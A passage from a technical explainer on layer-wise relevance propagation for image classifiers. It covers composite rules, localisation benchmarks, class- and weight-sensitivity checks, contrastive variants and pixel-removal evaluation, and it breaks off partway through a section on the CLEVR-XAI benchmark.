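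The composite treats max pooling as average pooling and applies the rule used for the surrounding layers. The ε rule therefore applies to the six upper convolutions and two pooling layers. If every neuron along a path had a weighted sum equal to its layer's root mean square, each of these eight layers would pass on 80% of the relevance it received, and all eight together would pass on 17%. The heatmap can add up to much less than the logit, so a region's total relevance is not a reliable measure of its share of the score.

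Montavon draws the relevance at four depths to see what each part of the network adds. The map has 7 × 7 positions just below the fully connected layers, then 28 × 28, 56 × 56 and 224 × 224. If a heatmap is noisy, drawing its intermediate maps shows roughly where the noise starts.

The tutorial also describes a smaller version for handwritten digits, with the pure rule at the top, the ε rule below it with ε set to a tenth of the typical weighted sum, the γ rule below that with γ = 0.1, and the box rule at the pixels. This needs four weighted layers, but the network has three, so the printed code applies the ε rule at the output layer and never uses its setting for the pure rule. The effect on a confident prediction is probably small, but anyone adapting the code should print the rule each layer gets.

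### Other boundaries and other networks

The reasons for these placements are plausible, but *EVO-LRP* points out that nobody has rigorously validated them. Its own search doesn't validate them either, because it uses one rule for all layers of VGG-16 and tunes only that rule's value at each layer.

Researchers also switch rules at different layers. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) uses γ = 0.25 in layers 1 to 17 and γ = 0, which is equivalent to gradient × input, in layers 18 to 35, with no ε stage in the middle. The stated reason is that explanations need robustness most in the first layers.

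*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the box rule in the first convolution, γ in all the other convolutions, and ε in the fully connected layers. It tested γ values from 0 to 0.25, as well as the limit of infinite γ. At the higher values, localisation was good at every depth in both networks tested. According to the paper, ε already localises well at the final layer, and the lower layers need to preserve the signs found there, which γ does by suppressing negative contributions. This is some evidence for the general order of the rules, but not for a separate ε section in the upper convolutions.

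Secondary descriptions can get the order of the rules wrong. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that composites are more faithful in practice than any single rule, but it places γ in the upper layers of deep classifiers, while Montavon's code uses it in the lower ones.

A composite may not be the best choice for other kinds of network. Samek and colleagues report that LRP-ε worked well on a convolutional network for classifying text. The positive-only rule tends to be too unselective on image classifiers, but it worked very well for deciding which parts of a network to prune. It also did better than a composite of ε and αβ on a network that answers questions about synthetic scenes. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, because it has no parameter to tune.

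### Ready-made composites in software

The ready-made composites in Zennit include these five.

| Name in Zennit | Fully connected layers | Convolution layers | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | LRP-ε | Positive-only rule | Positive-only rule |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | LRP-ε | Positive-only rule | Flat rule |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | LRP-ε | α = 2, β = 1 | α = 2, β = 1 |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | LRP-ε | α = 2, β = 1 | Flat rule |
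| EpsilonGammaBox | LRP-ε | LRP-γ | Box rule |

In EpsilonPlus, ε is 10⁻⁶, so the fully connected layers effectively use the rule without ε. EpsilonGammaBox requires the user to supply the pixel bounds.

EpsilonGammaBox resembles the VGG-16 composite but uses γ in the upper six convolutions, where Montavon uses ε. It also keeps winner-takes-all for max pooling. To reproduce Montavon's version, a user can assign rules to layers by name with Zennit's NameMapComposite and replace the pooling layers separately. Zennit accepts a function in place of a fixed ε, so the value can depend on the layer's weighted sums.

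Users can also change one part of a built-in composite. Zennit puts the user's entries ahead of its own and applies the first entry that matches each layer. Adding an LRP-γ entry for convolutions to EpsilonPlusFlat therefore replaces the positive-only rule and leaves the other rules unchanged. A layer that matches no entry, as can happen with a custom layer, keeps its ordinary gradient, and Zennit gives no warning.

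### Measuring localisation

Kohlbrenner and colleagues say they were the first to quantify what composites add. They tested CaffeNet on PASCAL VOC 2007 and VGG-16 on ImageNet. CaffeNet was trained on the 2012 edition of VOC and reached a mean average precision of 72% on the 2007 photographs. Many of these photographs show several kinds of object, so about 10,000 images gave about 15,000 image-class pairs, with one heatmap for each. VGG-16 had a top-five accuracy of 90% on the ImageNet test images. For this network, they used the 50,000 validation images, which have one labelled class each. They always explained the labelled class, even when the network predicted a different one.

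Both datasets mark objects with bounding boxes. The first measure, μ, is the fraction of positive relevance that falls inside the box:

μ = R_in / R_tot

Large objects make a high μ easy to achieve, so the second measure corrects for the size of the box:

μ_w = μ × S_tot / S_in

R_in and R_tot are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and S_in and S_tot are the areas of the box and the image in pixels. If a box covers 20% of the image and holds 60% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.6 and μ_w is 3. If it covers 80% and holds 96%, μ is 0.96 but μ_w is only 1.2. An average of μ_w therefore depends mainly on small objects, while an average of μ gives every object the same weight.

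Neither measure includes negative relevance. A heatmap still gets a μ of 0.83 if it has 5 units of positive relevance and 10 units of negative relevance inside the box, and 1 unit of positive relevance outside.

Both measures also assume that the network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues replaced the pixels inside the bounding box with the training set's mean values and recorded the change in the true class's logit, then did the same with the pixels outside the box. For equal occluded areas, occluding the object lowered the logit more than occluding the context, on both datasets and especially for small objects.

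This justifies using localisation to compare averages over thousands of images. The context may still be relevant, though, so the ideal μ is probably below 1. If a network recognises a particular boat partly by the water around it, a faithful heatmap will mark the water, which lowers its localisation score.

### What the composites gained

The table gives the average scores. The columns for small boxes include only objects whose box covers at most a quarter of the image. Guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution are other methods that compute heatmaps with a modified backward pass.

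| Method | VOC, μ_w | VOC, μ, small boxes | VOC, μ | ImageNet, μ_w | ImageNet, μ, small boxes | ImageNet, μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat | 2.716 | 0.307 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.397 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 2.475 | 0.276 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat | 2.598 | 0.301 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.306 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
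| Pure rule throughout | 2.128 | 0.236 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| α = 2 throughout | 1.843 | 0.205 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.332 | 0.706 |
| α = 1 throughout | 1.486 | 0.163 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.306 | 0.699 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.212 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.312 | 0.710 |
| PatternAttribution | – | – | – | 1.591 | 0.303 | 0.698 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.128 | 0.547 |

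The second version of the paper mislabels the ImageNet row with a weighted score of 1.797 as "α = 2 throughout", so that label appears twice. The correct label, given in the first version, is the α = 2 composite without the flat rule. Someone who reads only the second version would conclude that a uniform rule came second on ImageNet.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly and consistently outperform the other methods. The VOC results support this, since all four composites beat every other method in every column of the table.

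On ImageNet, only the composite with α = 2 and the flat rule does so. The α = 1 composites beat the uniform α = 2 rule by just 0.002 on the weighted score, 1.704 to 1.702, and fall below it on the unweighted score, 0.690 to 0.706. Three of the four composites have a lower unweighted score than either uniform αβ setting. The paper gives no error bars, but a difference of 0.002 would not matter in practice even if it were statistically reliable. For small boxes, all four composites still beat the best uniform rule, by 0.015 to 0.065.

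The paper also claims that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning the rules' parameters. As a test of this claim, the table below shows how much the weighted score changes when one choice is changed at a time.

| Change | VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| From uniform to composite, α = 1 | +1.178 | +0.095 |
| From uniform to composite, α = 2 | +0.632 | +0.095 |
| From α = 1 to α = 2, uniform | +0.357 | +0.093 |
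| From α = 1 to α = 2, composite | −0.189 | +0.093 |
| Adding the flat rule, α = 1 | −0.066 | 0.000 |
| Adding the flat rule, α = 2 | +0.241 | +0.105 |

Switching to a composite has by far the largest effect on VOC, but on ImageNet it adds no more than changing α or adding the flat rule with α = 2, so the claim holds for only one of the two tests.

With α = 1, the flat rule probably makes little difference because VGG-16's first-layer filters cover only 3 × 3 pixels, so it moves relevance within tiny patches and hardly changes the amount inside a box. It probably matters more with α = 2 because, without the flat rule, the first layer turns negative relevance into positive relevance. A neuron with relevance −1 sends −2 to the pixels that raised its sum and +1 to those that lowered it. Some of that +1 can land on the background, where it counts as a localisation error. The flat rule passes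 the −1 on as negative relevance, which the measures ignore.

### Why the two datasets disagree

The pure rule does better than both uniform αβ settings on VOC and worse than both on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor ImageNet result to gradient shattering, which can increase with depth; by their count, VGG-16 has 21 layers and CaffeNet has 13. They attribute the poor VOC results of uniform αβ to photographs with several objects, where it tends to mark every object regardless of the class being explained.

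Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment changed the network and the dataset together, so it can't separate them. ImageNet has a single label per image, which makes it a weak test of whether a heatmap distinguishes classes. Its boxes are also larger, averaging 55% of the image against 32% on VOC, so even a map that spreads over the whole object and its surroundings scores fairly well. The small advantage of composites there may be due more to the test than to VGG-16. Running VGG-16 and CaffeNet on the same multi-object photographs would largely separate the two explanations.

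The choice between a composite and α = 2 throughout makes little difference to localisation in photographs with one large object, but the VOC results strongly favour a composite for photographs with several objects. The uniform positive-only rule, which Samek and colleagues suggest as a first try on new ReLU networks, had the lowest VOC score of any method tested, at 1.486.

### The cat and the dog

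Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the difference with one photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. They use each rule to explain VGG-16's output for both classes.

| Rule | Heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" |
|---|---|
| Pure rule throughout | Dense speckle over the same areas for both classes |
| LRP-αβ throughout | Cleaner, but still the same areas for both classes |
| Composite, flat rule at the input only | Different for each class, with fine local features |
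| Composite, flat rule in the first three convolutions | Different for each class, with coarser features |
| Pure rule at the top, flat rule in all convolutions | Different for each class, but only a rough location |

Guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution also marked the same areas for both animals. Someone who saw only the "cat" heatmap from one of these methods could easily take the marks on the dog as evidence for the cat.

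The flat rule in the last row of the table ignores what the convolution layers computed, so the rough separation between the animals must already exist in the relevance that leaves the fully connected layers. LRP-αβ loses this separation when applied to the fully connected layers, and no rule in the layers below can restore it. Applying LRP-αβ only to the convolution layers preserves the separation and avoids the speckle of the pure rule.

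Composites can also give negative relevance to features that count against a class. Each training image had only one label, but the network still learned that a dog is not a cat, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues find that the composite heatmaps reflect this well. The appendix repeats the comparison on five more photographs, including one of a zebra and an elephant with almost equal logits (16.9 and 16.3). The uniform rules' failure is easiest to see in such a case, because the network detects strong evidence for both animals and useful heatmaps should show where the evidence for each one lies.

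## Checking that the heatmap depends on the class and on the weights

For the photograph of a cat and a dog, several rules gave nearly the same heatmap for both animals. Users can check for this fault in their own network by computing a heatmap for a second class on the same image. They can also replace the upper layers' weights with random numbers and see whether the heatmap changes. Neither check needs labelled objects, and each takes only a few extra passes through the network.

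### Explaining a second class

The check works best on an image with two different objects that the network recognises. The user computes a heatmap for each class with the same rules, divides each map by its sum and compares the results. Both logits should be positive, because under the positive-only rule a negative logit makes the whole map negative.

The heatmaps for two classes should differ only where the evidence for those classes differs. In the invented castle example, both heatmaps should mark the stone walls, but the battlements should count for "castle" and against "church". An image of a zebra next to an elephant is therefore a better test than one of two similar dog breeds, which share much of their evidence.

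To run the check on many images, one can compute the structural similarity index (SSIM) of the two maps. It compares the maps patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote-sensing images, uses this measure under the name Random Logit. It warns that the score can be high for a good reason, such as when something in the scene influences both classes.

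### Randomising the upper layers

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the weight check in 2018. It usually runs from the top down:

1. Compute the heatmap for one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with fresh random ones, as in an untrained network.
3. Compute the heatmap for the same class again and compare the two.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until the first layer.

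If the heatmap stays the same after the weights are randomised, it is probably generic and doesn't reflect the model's reasoning, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. The review also lists versions of this test that randomise one layer at a time, start from the bottom layer, or keep the weights and insert a random activation vector at some layer.

After step 2, the castle output combines the same features as before, but with meaningless weights. If the heatmap is sound, the features that receive relevance and the sign of that relevance should therefore change. Relevance can still go only to features that the lower layers detect, so some resemblance to the original heatmap should remain. Researchers disagree about how much resemblance is acceptable.

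### Products of non-negative matrices

In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf argue that positive-only rules nearly ignore the upper layers. This result led Sixt and Landgraf to examine deep Taylor decomposition.

The argument uses the matrix form of LRP, in which each layer has one matrix of shares. Under the positive-only rule, none of the shares are negative. The example below has three layers with two neurons each. The gap is the difference between the shares that the two upper neurons send to lower neuron 1.

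| Matrix | Column for upper neuron 1 | Column for upper neuron 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (top layer) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B (middle layer) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A (bottom layer) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B × C | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.2 |
| A × B × C | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.06 |

Suppose all the relevance for one class starts in the first neuron at the top, and all the relevance for another class starts in the second. After three layers, the relevance is split between the two pixels 58:42 for the first class and 52:48 for the second. Passing it through the same three layers again would make the splits nearly identical, at 55.5:44.5 and 55.1:44.9.

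For two-by-two matrices like these, the gap of a product is the product of the gaps, here 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06. If all the shares lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so adding layers can't widen the product's gap. In larger matrices, each column of the product is a weighted average of the columns below, and repeated averaging makes the columns more alike.

A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column. Once the product has rank one, any relevance entering at the top gives the same pattern at the pixels, and only its total and sign can change. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal if their neurons have no input in common.

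Fully connected layers meet these conditions. A 1 × 1 convolution doesn't mix positions, so the columns converge separately at each position. With overlapping 3 × 3 filters, which mix positions, the columns converge across the whole image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers. The theorem concerns an infinite product, but in a simulation with random non-negative matrices of VGG-16's sizes, seven multiplications were enough to make the columns agree to within rounding error.

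Negative shares can prevent the collapse. With α = 2 and β = 1, one neuron might send shares of 2 and −1 to two inputs while another sends them −1 and 2, which gives a gap of 3. Three such layers would raise the gap to 27. But if both neurons send 2 and −1, the gap is zero, so a signed rule does not always prevent the collapse.

### What the experiments found

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 validation images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images, with four convolution layers and two fully connected layers. To compute their measure, cosine similarity convergence (CSC), they started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and compared the directions of the results at each lower layer. A value of 1 means the directions are identical. In the three-layer example, the two classes start with a cosine similarity of 0 and end with 0.993.

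| Rule | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Pure rule | None |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Among the fastest; median above 0.999999 even on the small network |
| α = 2, β = 1 | At least 0.99 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50; noisy heatmaps |

The other two tests divided the methods in the same way. On VGG-16, the converging methods' heatmaps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Under top-down randomisation, the converging methods' maps stayed almost the same even after some convolution layers had random weights. This comparison allowed for a reversed sign, since a random last layer can turn a positive map negative.

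DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between an image's score and that of a reference image, was the only other modified backward rule to pass. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the interaction prevents convergence.

Composites helped on VGG-16, where the heatmaps changed with the weights because the fully connected layers used the pure rule. But convergence began as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutions, so the upper layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions but not select different details within them. On ResNet-50, composites didn't prevent convergence across the image. That network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutions work on 7 × 7 maps, which a few 3 × 3 filters cover completely.

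Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already found nearly identical heatmaps for different classes on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using the box rule at the pixels and the positive-only rule in the layers above. They attributed this to the ReLUs and max pooling, which determine which neurons can receive relevance regardless of the class. These can't be the whole cause, because the pure rule propagates relevance through the same active neurons and still gives different heatmaps for different classes.

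### What survives randomisation

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) note that several LRP variants do worse than gradient-based methods on the randomisation test, but clearly better on a test that blurs the most relevant patches and measures the drop in the class probability. They think this conflict is partly due to flaws in the randomisation test.

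One reason is that the lower layers keep their trained weights. If they don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above can make that patch relevant, whatever its weights. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above layer 12 and explained it with a composite. Facial features and the outline of a fish stayed visible, and grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the weights are randomised. Suppose a neuron has two groups with the same number of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. If the weights are random with mean zero and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is at most about 3%. The regions that excite the last trained layer are therefore likely to dominate the heatmap before and after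 randomisation.

Skip connections preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated strongly with the originals. Under LRP, the relevance passing through the convolution changed a lot, but the larger part passing through the skip connection barely changed. A faithful heatmap should stay similar in this case because the network's output stayed similar.

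### How SSIM rewards noise

The similarity measure causes a separate problem. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is negligible, a covariance of 0.9 gives 0.9 and a covariance of 0 gives 0. Two unrelated patches of random numbers have an expected covariance of zero, so a method that ignored the network and drew random pixels would get a nearly perfect score.

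The weight-randomisation test favours gradient-based methods because gradient shattering makes their maps noisy. Binder and colleagues show that comparing maps by rank correlation or mean squared error has the same weakness. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

A simple control is to compare the trained network's heatmaps for an image and a barely altered copy. If their SSIM is already low, a low SSIM after randomising the weights is little evidence that the heatmap depends on them.

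### Weighing the argument and the reply

The reply undermines the ranking but not the main objection to the uniform positive-only rule. Part of the evidence for that objection comes from comparing maps for two classes, which involves no random weights. Sixt and colleagues used the rule to explain VGG-16's outputs for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph, and the normalised maps were practically identical. Shared features explain some resemblance, but not a match this close. CSC also doesn't use SSIM, and noise can't make two maps point in the same direction.

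The pure rule's good result under randomisation is much weaker evidence, because the low similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation may come largely from speckle. The result does show that the heatmap depends on the upper layers.

The evidence on composites is harder to interpret. Sixt and colleagues see the outlines that remain after randomisation as a sign of convergence, while the reply implies that a faithful map should keep some of them. Both effects probably contribute to the outlines, but neither experiment shows how much each one does.

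A heatmap that always marks the most prominent object will do well in patch-removal tests if the class being explained is always that object's class, which makes the conflict with these tests less surprising. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, explained VGG-16's second most probable class. Masking the patch that the positive-only rule marked as most relevant raised that class's probability, and so did masking a random patch. They infer that the marked patch lay on the main object. A faithfulness test can therefore miss class insensitivity unless it also covers the second most probable class.

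### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer another explanation for the insensitivity to weights. They prove that in a network with one hidden layer, enough neurons and suitably random weights, rules that filter out negative terms produce a map approximately proportional to the input image. Randomising the weights then changes the map little, because it resembles the image either way.

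This account is compatible with the rank-one account, although Zheng and colleagues present it as a rival. Rank one means that every class gives the same pattern, and alignment with the input suggests what that pattern looks like. Zheng and colleagues interpret the map as the input information that the model uses. This may be useful, but a map that looks the same for an untrained network can't show what a network learned from training.

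*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the randomisation test to SplitLRP, a variant that writes the network as a difference of two convex functions. The maps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and an edge-pattern similarity of about 0.99. The version with the split at layer 26 was most sensitive to the random weights. The paper acknowledges the test's known shortcomings, but noise can't explain scores this close to 1.

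*Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes that relevance takes through the network, rather than the finished heatmaps. It finds that the distance between the probability distributions of these routes separates trained from randomised networks even where their heatmaps look alike. So the backward pass can depend on the weights even when this isn't visible in the heatmap. That matters to someone studying the internal layers, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the heatmap.

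The remote-sensing study uses a version of the weight test that measures how complex the explanation is after randomisation, instead of comparing two maps with SSIM.

### Signed rules in the top layers

The simplest remedy is to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, as the standard composites do. These rules keep the signs of the contributions, so the relevance vectors entering the convolutions can differ greatly between classes. In the three-layer example, if the relevance entering at the top is 3 and −2 for one class and −2 and 3 for the other, the pixels receive 0.70 and 0.30 for the first class and 0.40 and 0.60 for the second. Without negative relevance at the top, the most different maps possible were 0.58 and 0.42 for one class and 0.52 and 0.48 for the other.

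The matrices below are the same for both classes, so the signed top layer offsets the convergence but doesn't remove it. Six positive-only layers would reduce these two classes to 56:44 and 54:46. This may explain why composites help VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, more than ResNet-50. If the two heatmaps still match, the next step is to extend LRP-ε into the upper convolutions or use LRP-γ there, then repeat the check.

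### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues subtract a second heatmap that represents everything except the target class:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

Both maps start from the same total, the target's logit S. There are two ways to build the dual map. One starts each of the N − 1 other class outputs with an equal share, S / (N − 1). The other starts from the target output again but reverses the signs of its last-layer weights.

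The castle example shows that these versions measure different things. In the table, the positive-only rule is applied to the last layer, with church as the only other class, before the formula removes negative values at the pixels.

| Feature | Castle map | Castle minus church | Castle minus reversed castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone walls | 5.4 | −1.35 | 5.4 |
| Battlements | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
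| Steeple | 0 | −2.25 | −9 |

Subtracting the church map leaves only the battlements positive, because the walls support both classes. Using the reversed weights instead keeps the walls, because this compares evidence for "castle" with evidence against it. Subtracting the church map therefore suits the question "why a castle and not something else?"

On images with zebras and elephants, both versions marked the right animal, while ordinary LRP marked both animals. To test the maps on the ImageNet validation set, Gu and colleagues covered a 9 × 9 patch at the most relevant point and recorded the drop in the correct class's activation.

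| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Positive-only LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The gain on VGG-16 is small, and guided backpropagation does best there even though its maps hardly depend on the class. Like other tests of the main object, this one gives class-sensitive maps little advantage. The contrastive maps had a clearer advantage over ordinary LRP in a test of whether the relevance fell inside the object's bounding box.

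Sixt and colleagues point out that contrast doesn't stop the matrices from converging. In the three-layer example, the difference between the maps is 0.06 and −0.06, and after six layers it would be 0.0036 and −0.0036. Rescaling the colours makes both differences look equally vivid, so the size of the difference before rescaling is worth reporting. A contrastive map also adds up to about zero before the formula removes negative values, so a region's total is no longer a share of the logit.

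### Softmax-gradient LRP

With 1,000 classes, the first contrastive version subtracts as little for an elephant standing next to the zebra as for a teapot that isn't there. Iwana and colleagues instead weight each class by its probability. If p_t is the target's probability and p_n that of another class, the starting relevances are

R_t = p_t (1 − p_t) and R_n = −p_t p_n

These are the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to the logits, and they add up to zero. The backward pass then uses the positive-only rule and the box rule, and the method removes negative values at the pixels.

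In Montavon's castle photograph example, the four named classes would have probabilities of 0.69, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.01 if they were the only classes. The table scales the target's starting relevance to 1.

| Class | Logit | Contrastive LRP | Softmax-gradient LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 11.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Church | 9.5 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Monastery | 9.4 | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| Street sign | 7.1 | −0.33 | −0.05 |

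Softmax-gradient LRP removes most of what the castle shares with its closest rivals and hardly penalises the street sign.

Iwana and colleagues tested softmax-gradient LRP on VGG-16 with 50,000 images, masking patches of one to nine pixels across. For the correct class, it lowered the probability more than ordinary or contrastive LRP at every patch size, though Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse class map with guided backpropagation, did slightly better for patches of five pixels or more. For the second most probable class, which is the more relevant test of class sensitivity, softmax-gradient LRP did best at every size.

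The method did poorly on objects that fill the image and on minor objects, such as chocolate sauce on a dish, where the other classes overwhelm the target. Very confident predictions can also cause a numerical problem. At a probability of 0.999, the target starts with a relevance of only about 0.001, and if the software rounds the probability to 1, the target starts with none. Computing 1 − p_t as the sum of the other probabilities reduces this risk.

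## Measuring which rules explain the network best

Comparing heatmaps for two classes can rule out a bad set of rules, but several sets usually pass, and the comparison doesn't rank them. Researchers rank them with two kinds of test. One removes pixels in order of relevance and records how the network's score changes. The other uses a task designed so that the correct explanation is known. The two kinds of test often give conflicting results for the same rule.

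### Removing pixels in order of relevance

Bach and colleagues introduced the first kind in 2015 as pixel-flipping, which replaces one pixel at a time. In 2017, Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to regions and summarised the result as the area over the score curve. A typical version has four steps:

1. Divide the heatmap into patches and add up the relevance in each.
2. Sort the patches by relevance.
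3. Replace the first patch in the image with a neutral filling, run the network and record the score.
4. Repeat with the next patch until none are left, then average the scores.

With a good heatmap, the score falls quickly when the most relevant patches are removed first, so a lower average score is better. When the least relevant patches are removed first, the score should stay high for as long as possible.

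Suppose a photograph has four patches. Two show towers, which add 6 in total to the castle score whether one or both are present. The other two show a wall, which adds 2, and a traffic sign, which subtracts 1, so the score is 7. All three heatmaps below conserve this score.

| Patch | Heatmap A | Heatmap B | Heatmap C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left tower | 3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Right tower | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Wall | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
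| Sign | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The next table shows the score after each removal.

| Order | Heatmap | Intact | 1 gone | 2 gone | 3 gone | 4 gone | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | A or C | 7 | 7 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Most relevant first | B | 7 | 7 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Least relevant first | A or C | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Least relevant first | B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5.8 |

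Heatmap A does better in the first order and B in the second. The score drops only if both towers are removed early, which favours a heatmap that marks both. One tower is enough to keep the score up, so B is not penalised in the second order for leaving the other unmarked.

Heatmap C ties with A in both orders, although it marks the sign as evidence for the castle. The test uses only the order of the patches, so it can't detect a relevance score that is wrongly positive or negative unless the error changes that order. This is a serious limitation when choosing between a positive-only rule and a signed one.

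The choice of what replaces the deleted pixels also affects the measurement. A grey square on a snowy field has hard edges that the network may respond to, and such images are unlike those it was trained on. An alternative, Remove and Retrain, deletes the most relevant pixels from every training image and trains the network again. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* objects that this evaluates explanations on a different network from the one in use.

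### Tuning γ and ε by pixel removal

*In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022), a master's thesis from Berlin, searched for the best rule settings for VGG-16. It divides each image into 784 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and fills removed patches by inpainting, which extends the surrounding colours into the hole. The result looks more natural than random values, but inpainting can also restore removed evidence. For example, a hole in an animal's flank is filled with something that resembles fur.

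The search covered two composites. The first was Montavon's VGG-16 composite, with γ in the lower convolutions and ε in the upper ones. The second used only γ between the pixels and the upper layers, with γ falling from 0.5 near the pixels to zero near the output. For each composite, Bermúdez Schettino tried 16 values from 0 to 1 for each of two settings, giving 256 combinations.

| Composite | Order of removal | Best settings | Area under the curve |
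|---|---|---|---|
| Montavon's | Most relevant first | γ = 0.27, ε = 1.0 | 243 (lower is better) |
| Decreasing γ | Most relevant first | γ = 0.14, then 0.04 | 251 |
| Montavon's | Least relevant first | γ = 0.14, ε = 1.0 | 629 (higher is better) |
| Decreasing γ | Least relevant first | γ = 0.07 in both groups | 605 |

The best γ in the first row is almost the same as the 0.25 in Montavon's tutorial, but the optimum is broad. When the most relevant patches are removed first, in the thesis it spans roughly 0.1 to 1 for γ and 0.4 to 1 for ε. These results give some support to values that people had chosen by eye, and to using γ above zero in the lower convolutions. They don't show where to switch from one rule to the next, because the search kept those boundaries fixed.

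The smaller γ in the third row makes sense because removing the least relevant patches first means starting with those that have negative relevance, which a large γ suppresses. The thesis makes the stronger claim that the best γ for this order is closest to zero, but its own best settings don't quite match that.

The best ε is the largest value tried, so the optimum could be higher, although results seemed to change little above 1 in preliminary runs. Because this composite scales ε to each layer, a neuron of typical strength passes on half its relevance at ε = 1.0, and six such layers in a row leave less than 2%. This setting is therefore unsuitable for reading a region's relevance as a share of the logit. Pixel removal doesn't penalise this loss of relevance, because the order of the patches can stay the same.

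In the thesis, Bermúdez Schettino chose and scored the settings on the same 50 images, all of axolotls. The two composites differ by only 3 to 4%, and Bermúdez Schettino calls the visible differences between the best heatmaps negligible. Simplicity is a fair reason to prefer the composite that uses γ alone.

Removing patches in random order gave the same score at every setting, as it should, because the heatmap then has no influence. This is a useful control for anyone writing their own test. The thesis also found that adding ε without matching its sign or scaling it to the layer gave a few patches relevance several orders of magnitude too large. The same code produced a clean heatmap for another photograph, so one clean result doesn't prove that an implementation is stable.

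### Questions about synthetic scenes

CLEVR-XAI tests heatmaps on scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface. The network answers questions about the objects, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A program generated both the scenes and the questions, so it can also mark every pixel of the object that a question is about. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions, each about one target object, and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparing or locating objects.

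The benchmark has two measures. Mass accuracy is the fraction of total relevance that falls on the target. For a target of K pixels, rank accuracy counts how many of the K most relevant pixels lie on the target. An invented image of eight pixels, four of them on the target, shows how the two measures can differ.

| Heatmap | Target pixels | Background pixels | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
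| Sharp | 8, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Even | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

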